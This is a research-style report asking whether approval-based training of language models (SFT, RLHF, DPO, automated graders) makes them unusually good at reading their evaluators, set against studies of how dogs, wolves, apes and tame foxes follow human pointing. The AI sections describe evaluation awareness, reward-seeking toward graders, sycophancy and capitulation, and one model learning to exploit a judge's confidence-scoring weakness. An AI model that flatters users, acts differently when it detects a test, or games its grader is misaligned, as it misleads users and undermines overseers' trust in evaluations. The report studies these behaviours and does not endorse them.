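# Does training on human approval make AI models skilled at reading their evaluators?

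## What reading an evaluator means, and how language models are trained

Dogs find hidden food by following a person's pointing or gaze more readily than chimpanzees do. Hare, Brown and colleagues (2002) argued in *The domestication of social cognition in dogs* that selection during domestication gave dogs this skill. Human approval also shapes large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so these models may have acquired a special skill at reading whoever judges them.

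The answer depends partly on who the evaluator is. In this report, an evaluator is any person or system that judges a model's output: a user, a paid rater, a second network that predicts what raters like, an automated grader, or a safety tester. Different evaluators are used at different stages of training, and people are directly involved in only some of those stages.

### Text prediction and imitation

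A language model begins as a network that predicts text. Developers feed it a passage, have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjust its numerical weights to make the token that came next in the passage more probable. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text to produce a base model. The AI company Reflection used 23.8 trillion tokens for its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

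At this stage, the network is scored only on how well it predicts the text, and nobody approves or disapproves of its output. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, stress that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. But the text contains a great many examples of people judging one another, in marked essays, product reviews, interview advice and forum quarrels. A network will better predict how a teacher's comment on a weak essay continues if it learns something about teachers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cites an influential view that models learn many personas, or characters, from such text, and that later training selects the assistant from among them. A base model may therefore be quite skilled at reading evaluators before any evaluator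 has scored it.

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question instead of an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, calls this "knowledge without behavior". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adds the behaviour. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the network to reproduce the responses, using the same next-token prediction that trained the base model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, and the training set contained roughly 13,000 prompts.

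Other models now write much of this material. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. For the version that reasons at length before it answers, the team generated many of the SFT responses with two existing models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and used automatic checks to discard wrong answers in areas such as coding. OpenAI also mentions responses from both humans and existing models in a May 2025 post about its ChatGPT updates.

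Human approval enters SFT only indirectly. A person wrote each example or chose the filter that selected it, but nobody scores the model's own outputs, and SFT does not reward the model for working out who is reading them.

### Preference training

Preference training does bring in judgments of whole responses, usually the model's own. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to the choices:

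P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher wins about 88%. A choice between two responses may not show how strongly the rater preferred one, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. It also doesn't record the reason for the preference, so correctness, tone, length and agreement with the rater are all combined in a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the task as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy choices by people whose preferences may differ.

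In the last step the model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise as

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, KL measures how far apart their probabilities lie, and β sets the price of moving away. The ideal solution has a simple form:

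π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The solution multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. With β = 1, if one response scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of about 2.7. At the ideal solution, preference training therefore promotes responses that the starting model could already have written, even if only rarely. The formula doesn't specify how the network identifies high-scoring responses. It might build a representation of the rater, or it might follow a crude rule that happens to match the rater's preferences.

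Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. They rearranged the solution above to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities: r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. Developers can therefore train the model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In the basic version, they collect all the pairs beforehand, so no judge reacts to what the model writes during training.

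InstructGPT's judges were the same small team of contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general. Paid raters still do this work, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Users can be judges as well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) explains that the company has used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers as a training signal.

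But preference training does not have to involve human approval. Developers can ask a language model to compare the responses, which costs less than asking people but may carry over the judging model's biases, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues did not compare responses at all. They took one answer from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and one from a much smaller model in the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B), and labelled the larger model's answer as the preferred one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the chat version also uses pairs that a GPT model judged. Researchers often use Olmo's checkpoints to find out which stage of training produced a behaviour, but a change at the DPO stage of the reasoning version is weak evidence about the effects of human approval.

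### Automated graders

The newest large stage is reinforcement learning with automated graders. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. For mathematics, the grader may compare the final answer with a known solution, and for code it may run tests. When a program can't check the response, a language model can grade it against a written rubric. Ettinger and colleagues used both kinds of grader on roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training entirely for work with checkable answers.

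Reflection's Beam, from November 2026, is an example of how training now combines different kinds of evaluator. The company trained one version of the model on technical tasks and another on conversation and safety. On software tasks, solutions that passed their tests went to a second judge, a model instructed to look for cheating, and flagged solutions lost their credit. For open-ended conversation, human annotators rated responses to 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks, scoring them on nine attributes (one of which, tone, explicitly penalizes sycophancy) and comparing them with a reference response. The annotators valued thorough coverage most while the model was weak, and gave more weight to focus as it improved. Reflection used their ratings to calibrate a reward model, so human judgment was still the stated standard for good conversation, but the model was trained on the reward model's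 scores. Reflection then merged the two versions by training a single model to match their token probabilities, without any outside reward.

Developers also repeat these steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in production as a continuing process in which preference data, safety policies and reward models keep changing. A model may therefore face many evaluators with different preferences during its development, which could make the ability to tell them apart more useful than any single style.

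### Detecting, inferring and acting

Reading an evaluator has three parts: detecting that something is judging the output, inferring what the judge rewards, and using both to choose a response. A model can do any one of these without the others. It might recognise a safety test without knowing which answer the tester wants. Or it might infer from a user's remarks that the user is proud of a poem, without recognising that the user's reaction is also a score.

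Researchers study test detection under the name "evaluation awareness." *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines this as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, meaning ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for models that condition their reasoning or responses on cues that they are being tested, which combines detecting a test with acting on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that the term covers several partly related phenomena rather than a single property. The narrower *EvalDetectBench* definition is more useful here because a model can notice a test without changing its behavior. That definition also leaves out whether the model mentions the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, has separate measures for spontaneous remarks about being tested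 and for the ability to identify tests on request. A model that makes no such remarks may still have the ability.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks that grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automated scorer in a test, or a monitor that watches a model in use. Reward-seeking can vary by context, so a model might seek reward on coding tasks that resemble its training but not in casual chat. The definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. It doesn't require the model's beliefs about its grader to be accurate, so a model that consistently acts on false beliefs would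 be a strong reward-seeker even though it reads its grader poorly.

### Ability and disposition

A model may be able to read an evaluator without being inclined to please one. Suppose a user shares a short story and mentions having worked on it for two years. The model could correctly predict that praise would earn the best rating, and say so if asked, yet reply that the ending does not work. It might even use its reading of the user by starting with the scenes that succeed. Rafailov and colleagues similarly distinguish what a model knows from what it does. They write that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

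A model can also please its evaluators without being able to read them. Suppose a model meets every objection with an apology and a change of mind. This will please most people who object, and training that rewards their pleasure will strengthen the habit. But the model would respond the same way to a teacher who objected only to test whether it would stand by a correct answer. Højmark and colleagues point out more generally that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing the reward process at all. Reflection's engineers may have run into an example of this. They had a judge grade factual answers partly on how confident they were, and the judge inferred confidence from the wording. The model learned to exploit that weakness until the engineers simplified the scheme. It could have learned this without any notion of a judge, because training makes rewarded phrasing more common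 either way.

A test can distinguish reading an evaluator from habit only if it varies what the evaluator wants and checks whether the response changes to match. In the food-finding task for dogs, the food may be in either container, so a dog that always went left would do no better than chance. But if every user in a test wants agreement, a model that always agrees would do well without reading the user.

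Sycophancy is limited evidence that a model reads its evaluator, because it is a disposition that could come from a close reading of the user or from a blanket habit. It covers agreeing with or flattering a user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or candour. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) doesn't require the answer to be false. It counts a response as sycophantic if the model affirms the user by giving up independent judgment, which excludes warmth, politeness and honest agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates flattery from agreement, since a model can praise an argument while rejecting its conclusion. Another common form is capitulation, in which a model drops a stated answer when the user objects.

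### What would make the skill special

Anyone who understands people well will tend to understand evaluators well, because most evaluators are people or imitate them. A model that learned a lot about people from text could therefore read its evaluators without approval training. Approval training builds a special skill at reading evaluators only if it improves that skill more than it improves comparable social skills, such as predicting where a character in a story will look for lost keys. If both improve equally, the model has simply become better at understanding people, or at answering questions.

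It is hard to choose a baseline for that comparison. A base model may fail a question about a rater's preferences because it does not reliably answer questions at all, so an improvement between the base model and the finished assistant could come from learning the question-and-answer format. The SFT checkpoint is a fairer baseline, but it may already reflect human approval indirectly. The chat version of Olmo 3 was trained at that stage on responses by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and a model that imitates assistants shaped by human approval may pick up some of their habits. Even base models are now trained on such material. For example, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo 3's text-prediction stage.

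Preference training could also make a model use an existing ability more often. Its answers would then follow the evaluator's wishes more closely, even though its understanding of evaluators had not improved. To tell better understanding from more frequent use, an experimenter can ask the model before and after training which of two responses a given rater would choose. The experimenter can then compare any gain in accuracy with the change in how the model behaves towards that rater.

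## Experiments comparing dogs with apes and wolves

Most of the evidence that dogs read people unusually well comes from the object choice task. An experimenter hides food in one of two opaque containers, out of the animal's sight, and then gives a cue by pointing at the right container, looking at it, tapping it or placing a marker on it. The animal may choose only one. An animal that guesses will find the food half the time, so one that does clearly better over many trials must have some information about where the food is.

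An animal that chooses the right container could be smelling the food. Experimenters check for this by running some trials without a cue, in which an animal that could smell the food would still find it. Hare and colleagues included such trials in their 2002 study, and neither their dogs nor their wolves did better than chance. Other teams make the containers smell the same. Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, scented both bowls with food before each experiment. Some experimenters put food in both containers and let the animal eat only if it goes to the one they pointed at.

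The kind of point also matters, because an animal that is simply drawn to hands will reach the right container if the fingertip stays a few centimetres from it, without treating the gesture as a message. Researchers call this local enhancement. They therefore distinguish a proximal point, with the fingertip within about 40 cm of the container, from a distal one, made from further away. They also distinguish a dynamic point, which the experimenter holds until the animal chooses, from a momentary one, which lasts a second or two and ends before the animal is free to move. A momentary distal point is a stricter test because the hand is never near the food and the animal has to remember where the hand pointed.

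### Three hypotheses and four experiments

Hare and colleagues began with a puzzle about chimpanzees. Chimpanzees follow a person's gaze past distracting objects and behind barriers, and they understand that a barrier can block someone's view. Yet most don't use a person's look or point to choose between two containers, and the ones that do learn usually need dozens of trials, while many dogs succeed from the first trial.

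In *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2012) suggest why an animal that can follow gaze might still fail. The container is uninteresting in itself, so the animal has to infer why a person would draw attention to it, and may also need to expect that the person is trying to help.

Hare and colleagues considered three explanations for the dogs' success. According to the canid generalization hypothesis, dogs inherited the skill from wolves, which hunt in groups and have to respond to packmates and prey. Wolves should then do at least as well as dogs. According to the human exposure hypothesis, each dog learns the skill by living with people, so dogs with more human contact should do better and young puppies should do poorly. According to the domestication hypothesis, the skill comes from selection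 for communicating with people, so dogs should outperform even wolves raised by people, and differences in human contact should matter little.

The experimenters first tested 11 dogs and 11 chimpanzees. An experimenter reached towards the correct container, looked at it and marked it with a wooden block. Each animal had 18 trials and needed 13 correct choices to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Nine dogs used the cue successfully by this kind of test, but only two chimpanzees did.

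The comparison with wolves tested seven adults of each species, all reared by people, with three cues. The experimenter looked at the bowl while pointing to it and tapping it, looked and pointed without tapping, or pointed while looking at the animal. Dogs found more food than wolves with every cue. All seven dogs beat chance when the cue included tapping, five did so with looking and pointing, and four with pointing alone. No wolf beat chance on any single cue, but as a group the wolves did so with looking and pointing, and also across all three cues combined.

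To test whether dogs are simply better at any game run by a person, Hare and colleagues let five dogs and five wolves watch an experimenter hide food, then made them wait before choosing. Four of the five animals in each species beat chance, and the two species did not differ in performance.

Finally, they tested 32 puppies aged 9 to 26 weeks. Some had lived with human families, and others had stayed in a kennel with their littermates and seen people for only a few minutes a day. Neither upbringing nor age made a detectable difference. When the experimenter looked and pointed at the bowl, three of six family-reared puppies and five of six kennel puppies individually did better than chance. Puppies also beat chance as a group when the experimenter only turned and looked at the bowl, but they found this cue harder.

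These results fit the domestication hypothesis better than either rival, although the samples were very small. A memory test with five animals per species or a comparison of two groups of six puppies could easily miss a real difference. The kennel puppies also had some human contact every day, so the experiment only compared more contact with less.

### Dogs and apes

Later work has been hardest on the comparison with apes. Clark, Elsherif and Leavens (2019), in *Ontogeny vs. phylogeny in primate/canid comparisons*, reviewed 71 object choice studies covering 2,064 dogs and 470 nonhuman primates, most of them great apes. They found that researchers had tested the two groups in systematically different ways:

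| | Dogs | Nonhuman primates |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier between animal and experimenter | under 1% | 99% |
| Close daily contact with people | 91% | 6% |
| Experimenter pointed across the body | 18% | 74% |
| Fingertip near the container | 26% | 84% |
| Point held until the animal chose | 42% | 90% |
| Median distance between containers | 155 cm | 58 cm |

Primates usually take the pointing test from inside a cage, for the experimenter's safety. Most of them had met people mainly through routine care, while most of the dogs were pets. But primates usually got an easier version of the cue, in which the experimenter held the point. Among animals tested with several cues, both dogs and primates did better with this version. The dogs' advantages came more from their upbringing, the absence of a cage and experimenters pointing with the arm nearer the food.

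Clark and colleagues conclude that the species difference disappears once the animals are matched on relevant history and procedure, but their data can't establish this. Only three of the primates, all infant chimpanzees, took the test without a barrier, so the review could not estimate how barriers affect apes. The review does show that existing studies can't separate the effect of being a dog from the effect of how people raise and test dogs.

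Experiments that put dogs in ape-like conditions have given mixed results. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, used a child's playpen as the cage. In the first experiment, 31 pet dogs each had up to four trials inside the pen and four outside it, while the experimenter held a finger about 10 cm from the correct cup. The median score was 88% inside and 100% outside, a difference that chance could easily explain. The second experiment tested 34 dogs with a harder point, made across the body. The median was 50% for dogs in the pen and 75% for dogs outside it. This difference was not statistically significant either, although only the dogs outside the pen beat chance as a group. In both experiments, dogs were more likely to make no choice when they were in the pen. With only four trials per dog, the experiments could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

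The effect of cup spacing has been just as hard to interpret. Great apes do better when the cups are far apart, perhaps because food right in front of them distracts them from the gesture. In *The performance of domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) on two versions*, Clark and Leavens (2021) expected the same of dogs. But dogs in the playpen did better with the cups close together, the layout used in most ape studies (median 88%), than with the cups 2.5 metres apart (median 50%). Dogs outside the pen did equally well in both layouts. In an earlier experiment without a barrier, dogs scored about 15 percentage points lower when the cups were close. These results don't support a simple correction for converting an ape's score into a dog's.

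Kirchhofer and colleagues came closer to giving dogs and chimpanzees the same test. Their experimenter pointed to the one of two visible objects that she wanted and rewarded the animal for bringing it to her. The objects lay about 2.4 metres from her finger, so the animal could not succeed by approaching her hand. None of the 20 chimpanzees chose correctly more often than chance, although they handed over an object on about 96% of trials, so they were clearly willing to take part. Most of the dogs also failed, but nine of the 32 beat chance. To pass the two-sided statistical test, an animal needed at least 13 correct choices in 16 trials. A guesser would manage that only about once in 94 attempts, so luck would produce far fewer than nine successes among 32 dogs.

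Half of those dogs worked behind a barrier, which answers part of the usual objection. According to Clark and Leavens, the barrier made the dogs do significantly worse. The dogs and chimpanzees were still selected and raised differently. Another 34 dogs never reached the main test because they would not fetch objects in the warm-up, and seven more lost interest at the start. The researchers also chose chimpanzees that were willing to fetch, but the chimpanzees lived in social groups at a zoo or sanctuary, while all the dogs were family pets.

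Enculturated apes, which are raised in an environment rich in human interaction, do much better on the object choice task than apes from ordinary institutions. Clark and Leavens describe a study by Russell and colleagues of 20 bonobos and chimpanzees, matched by age and sex. Half had grown up in human foster care and half in standard nurseries. The fostered apes followed human cues significantly better, at about the level that earlier studies had reported for two-and-a-half-year-old children. Leavens and Clark have elsewhere listed 43 apes that passed some version of the task.

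So apes can learn to follow human pointing, and the failures of zoo chimpanzees are weak evidence of the species' limits. Dogs may still need much less contact with people to do equally well. The kennel puppies had only minutes of contact a day, whereas enculturated apes grow up surrounded by people. Clark and colleagues recommend measuring how each species' performance changes with the amount of contact, which no study has done.

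Even a perfectly matched test could not show that domestication was responsible, because dogs and chimpanzees differ in many other ways. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) argues for comparing dogs with other carnivorans (members of the order that includes cats, bears and seals), other social hunters and other domestic animals. It concludes that dog cognition does not look exceptional beside these groups. Clark and colleagues summarise its section on pointing as showing that seals, sea lions and dolphins succeed at high rates, and that pigs and goats have similar abilities to dogs.

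Seals and sea lions can follow a point although they are not domestic animals, so the skill evidently doesn't require a history of domestication. This undermines the claim that the skill is unique to dogs. Selection may still have made dogs better at it than their ancestors, and Lea and Osthaus deliberately treat dogs and wolves together in most of their comparisons.

Typical pet dogs follow human pointing more reliably than typical captive chimpanzees, but the studies comparing them don't show whether the difference comes from selection, upbringing or the test itself.

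### Dogs and wolves

Wolves are a better comparison than apes because they are the dog's closest living relatives and have similar bodies and senses. People can also raise wolf cubs and puppies in much the same way, and can test wolves on a leash in an open room instead of in a cage.

*Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (2021), by Salomons, Hare and colleagues, reports a much larger version of the original comparison, with 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies. The wolves had more human contact, because people raised them by hand while the dogs still lived with their mothers and littermates. The dogs still chose correctly on about 78% of pointing trials, compared with about 62% for the wolves. Of the puppies with enough trials for an individual test, 17 of 31 dogs and none of the 26 wolves did better than chance. The species did not differ on memory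 or inhibitory control, the ability to resist a tempting but unhelpful action.

This result is the strongest evidence in the pointing literature for the domestication hypothesis. If human contact were the main cause, the wolves should have done better than the dogs. If dog puppies simply matured faster or were better at tests, they should also have done better on memory and self-control. The wolves still showed some ability, since they scored 62%, above the 50% expected from guessing.

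Gácsi and colleagues had already found that the size of the gap depends on age. They tested hand-raised wolves and dogs at eight weeks, at four months and as adults, recording both their behavior and their choices. In the eight-week test, the experimenter pointed briefly with the hand close to the target. The wolves chose correctly 66% of the time and the dogs 61%, which was not a significant difference. But the wolves were so hard to manage that only 9 of 13 completed the test, even with a second attempt a week later, so the result leaves out the most uncooperative cubs.

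At four months, with the harder momentary distal point, seven dogs beat chance and seven wolves did not, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). In adulthood, eight wolves and eight pet dogs were about equally successful. Six of the wolves also had trials without a cue and performed at chance in them, which rules out smell as the explanation for their success.

The wolves' behaviour around people may have held them back. At every age they took longer than dogs to make eye contact with the experimenter and struggled more against the person holding them, and the youngest also bit more. Adult wolves that looked at the experimenter sooner did better. This correlation was strong (r = −0.86), but it comes from seven animals, and the researchers found no such correlation in cubs or in dogs of any age.

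Gácsi and colleagues propose a "synergistic hypothesis", in which selection made dogs calmer, better at restraining themselves and more willing to accept people as social partners. Puppies therefore look at people more, which gives them more chances to learn what people's gestures mean, and this rewards further looking. Wolves can reach the same level on this task, but they need intensive socialisation and more time.

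Other studies of adults also found little or no gap between dogs and wolves. Udell, Dorey and Wynne reported in 2008 that socialised wolves followed human cues better than dogs did. Gácsi and colleagues object that the experimenter was still visibly pointing when those wolves chose, and that the wolves had been specially trained with a clicker, a device that signals a coming reward. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* (2017) compared 12 wolves with 14 dogs living in packs under the same conditions, and with 12 pet dogs. All three groups responded similarly to communicative cues. The wolves were better at using causal cues to find the food, so domestication may have weakened some skills without changing how well dogs respond to communicative cues.

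This evidence has led some researchers back to the view that dogs inherited their abilities from wolves. *Differences in dogs’ and wolves’ human-directed greeting behaviour*, from July 2025, cites work in which extensively socialised wolves successfully communicated and cooperated with people to get food. It suggests that dogs' skills come from the communicative abilities of their cooperative ancestors and are not a new adaptation. This view can explain why adult wolves succeed, but not why hand-raised wolf puppies lag behind dog puppies that have had less human contact.

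### Genes and lifetime experience

Selection can only have produced the skill if animals once differed in it for genetic reasons. Emily Bray and colleagues (2021) looked for such differences in 375 eight-week-old puppies of known pedigree from a service dog organisation. The University of Arizona's *Puppies are Wired to Communicate With People, Study Shows* (2021) describes the tests. In two tests, an experimenter pointed to one of two overturned cups or placed a yellow block beside it. Both cups had a treat taped inside so that they smelled the same. In the other two tests, an experimenter spoke to the puppy in a high-pitched voice or gave it a treat in a container it could not open.

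The puppies beat chance from the first trial with both pointing and the block, and did not improve over the session. Bray and colleagues then used the pedigrees to estimate heritability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from genetic differences:

h² = V_G / V_P

V_P is the total variation among the puppies, and V_G is the genetic part. The estimate of heritability, V_G/V_P, is higher when close relatives have more similar scores than distant relatives do, beyond what a shared environment explains. It was more than 40% for following a pointing gesture and for how long a puppy looked at the person speaking to it.

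Cimarelli and Range (2022), in *Is dogs’ heritable performance in socio-cognitive tasks truly social?*, accept that the behaviour is heritable but doubt that it is specifically social. The experimenter held a finger close to the cup until the puppy chose, so the puppy could have solved the task through local enhancement, in which the finger simply draws attention to the cup. Puppies also did slightly better with the block than with the finger, yet heritability in the block test was below 20%. Such a large difference in heritability would be odd if both tests measured sensitivity to human communication.

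They suggest that differences in attention could explain the results instead. The pointing test always came after the block test, when the puppies may have been tired, and the finger was slightly further from the cup than the block had been. Puppies that could concentrate for longer would then have scored better, and the trait that runs in families may be concentration. The looking test has a similar problem, because the talking person was the only interesting thing in an empty pen. A moving object might have held a puppy's gaze just as well, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

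The two sides also describe the puppies' experience differently. According to the University of Arizona account, the puppies had had little one-to-one contact with people. Cimarelli and Range report that the puppies saw people every day and that their breeders had been asked to begin stimulation exercises on the fifth day of life. By eight weeks, the puppies could have learned a lot about hands and food without any formal training.

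Heritability also can't show whether dogs are, on average, better than wolves at following pointing, because it describes only differences among these puppies. Bray and colleagues showed that breeders could select for point-following today, which makes past selection plausible but isn't evidence that it happened.

Differences between breeds are more direct evidence of the effects of selection. *Effects of selection for cooperation and attention in dogs* (2009) compared working breeds that must keep constant visual contact with their owners to breeds that work independently or out of sight. All groups could follow a brief pointing gesture toward a target some distance from the hand, but the cooperative breeds did so better. The researchers think the cause may be a genetic tendency to respond to people and hold back other impulses, not a difference in cognitive ability. If so, breeders changed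 dogs' disposition to use human cues more than their ability to understand them.

This result also bears on the large puppy comparison by Salomons and colleagues, which used puppies from assistance-dog lines. Breeders of assistance dogs choose animals that work closely with people, so part of the gap between those puppies and the wolves may come from recent breeding rather than the original domestication.

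The main rival account attributes dogs' skill with human gestures mainly to lifetime experience. In *What did domestication do to dogs?*, Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010) argue that domestication is neither necessary nor sufficient for following human gestures, though they do not deny that it affects behaviour. Under their Two Stage Hypothesis, an animal must first accept people as social companions, which happens early in life, and then learn by conditioning that following human limbs leads to rewards. A pet dog sees a hand deliver food, toys and affection thousands of times. The account is not specific to dogs, so a suitably raised wolf should succeed and a dog without the right experience should fail.

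Dogs with less human contact do perform worse. In the review by Clark and colleagues, dogs in close daily contact with people outperformed dogs with little or no contact when the experimenter pointed with the nearer arm and when the point was momentary. *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication* (February 2025) cites several studies in which shelter dogs did relatively poorly, and treats experience as a serious alternative explanation to domestication. *Decreased risk-proneness with increasing age* (January 2025) reports that puppies get better at following a nearby point as they grow, whereas the original puppy experiment found no age effect.

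Udell and colleagues also point out that most of the world's dogs are not pets. They put the share of feral or untamed dogs at about 75%, and describe these dogs as typically unresponsive to people and often fearful or aggressive when given human attention. Researchers who recruit dogs from family homes are therefore studying an unusual sample of the species.

*Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity*, a 2017 study of dogs living on their own, found that pups followed a nearby point most readily, while juveniles mostly failed to, so the skill doesn't simply grow with experience. Pups have had the least time to learn about people, which makes their success hard to explain by conditioning alone. Adults were more likely to follow a point if they had just got food by following one. Puppies plausibly start out inclined to trust human gestures and later learn when that trust is rewarded.

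Research on gaze has produced similar results. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing*, from September 2024, found that well-socialised puppies of six to seven weeks already looked back and forth between a person and something else, as human children do. Extensively socialised wolves do not do this so early, but comparison with earlier studies suggested that puppies need close human contact to develop the behaviour. Very few of Bray's puppies looked to a person for help with the sealed container.

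Recent studies also put more weight on how much dogs like people. *Deference or sociability?*, from June 2026, reviews evidence that dogs gaze at people more than wolves do and stay near them for longer. One explanation, the hypersociability hypothesis, is that domestication gave dogs an exaggerated motivation to seek social contact. This would give them more practice at reading people without any direct selection for the skill, much as researchers have proposed for foxes bred for tameness.

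It is still unclear how dogs interpret pointing. *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 20 research sites tested 704 dogs to find out whether they follow a point more readily when the experimenter adds other social signals. In June 2026, the introduction to *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, a study of dogs and their owners, still described it as unclear how far dogs understand that the gesture is informative. A dog might treat the point as a message about food, an order to go somewhere, or just a movement that has led to a reward before.

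The evidence on wolves is much better controlled than the evidence on apes, and it supports a role for selection. Dog puppies follow human gestures earlier than wolf puppies do, despite having less human contact and no general advantage in memory or self-control. But well-socialised adult wolves can match dogs, at least on simple pointing, so the evidence doesn't show that only dogs can have this skill. Domestication most likely made dogs attend to people sooner and more willingly, so that they could learn the rest from ordinary life with people.

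## Tame foxes, Clever Hans and dogs under observation

Domestication could have made dogs good at following gestures even if nobody chose dogs for that skill. People may have just kept the animals that were not afraid of them. In *The domestication of social cognition in dogs*, Hare and colleagues favoured direct selection for social skill. In 2005 they tested the alternative on Siberian foxes that scientists had bred only for tameness.

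### Foxes bred for tameness

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started the breeding programme in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. He bred from the foxes that reacted least fearfully when a hand entered the cage. About 5% of males and 20% of females became parents in each generation, according to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*. In Harvard Magazine's *Best Friend Bests Chimp*, Hare says a researcher stood in front of the cage when the kits were four weeks old, and the kits that came forward later bred. The researchers also kept a control population that they did not breed for tameness. Nobody had selected or tested either population for following human gestures.

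Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes the four experiments that followed. In one, 11 tame fox kits and 11 dog puppies, all two to four months old, took an object choice task. The experimenter pretended to put food in both bowls, left it in only one, and then looked and pointed at that bowl until the animal chose. Over 18 trials the kits did as well as the puppies, and both did well above chance. They did not improve over the trials, so they probably hadn't learned the cue during the test. When the experimenter only looked at the kits, the ten tested this way could not find the food reliably, which rules out that they were finding it by smell.

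Hare and colleagues then gave the same task to tame and control foxes. Both groups did better than chance, but the tame foxes followed the gesture significantly more often.

The other two experiments used toys. The experimenter sat outside the pen and looked at, pointed at and touched one of two toys, making it move and give a small noise. The 17 tame foxes then touched the same toy more often than chance, while the 17 control foxes did not. When an object moved the toy and no person seemed to be involved, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The control foxes were more drawn to a toy moved by an object than to one moved by a person. They could evidently notice and respond to a moving toy, but the person's involvement seems to have put them off.

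These results favour the by-product account, in which selection against fear and aggression produced the skill indirectly. Hare and Tomasello (2005), in *Human-like social skills in dogs?*, proposed that dogs' social skills began the same way.

A simple calculation shows how a skill can appear without being a target of selection. Suppose an animal uses the gesture on a fraction a of trials and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

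a + (1 − a) / 2.

A frightened fox that uses the gesture on 20% of trials will be right 60% of the time, while a calm fox that uses it on 60% will be right 80% of the time. Both understand the gesture equally well when they attend to it, but breeding for calmness has raised the score by 20 points. The control foxes' success is consistent with this explanation, since it shows that foxes had some of the ability without selection for tameness.

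Selection for tameness could also produce the skill in other ways. The same genes may affect both traits, or the genes for each may lie close together on a chromosome and be inherited together. A calm kit may also learn more from people, as Gácsi and colleagues suggested for dogs. Research on other farm animals suggests that domestication often changes how readily animals act. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025), a report on fur farming, concludes that domestication mostly alters how easily a behaviour is triggered and has changed animals' cognitive capacities only marginally.

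The dog researchers Ádám Miklósi and József Topál doubted that reduced fear and aggression alone could explain dogs' behaviour. In unpublished data on about 160 dogs of different breeds, dogs that were aggressive towards a threatening person followed cues as well as friendly dogs did. Socialised wolves could follow cues almost as well as dogs, but extensive human contact did not make them better at starting communication with people. Miklósi and Topál suggested that selection had also changed dogs' attachment to people, their barking and their readiness to look at human faces, though they allowed that this readiness might be a by-product of reduced aggression.

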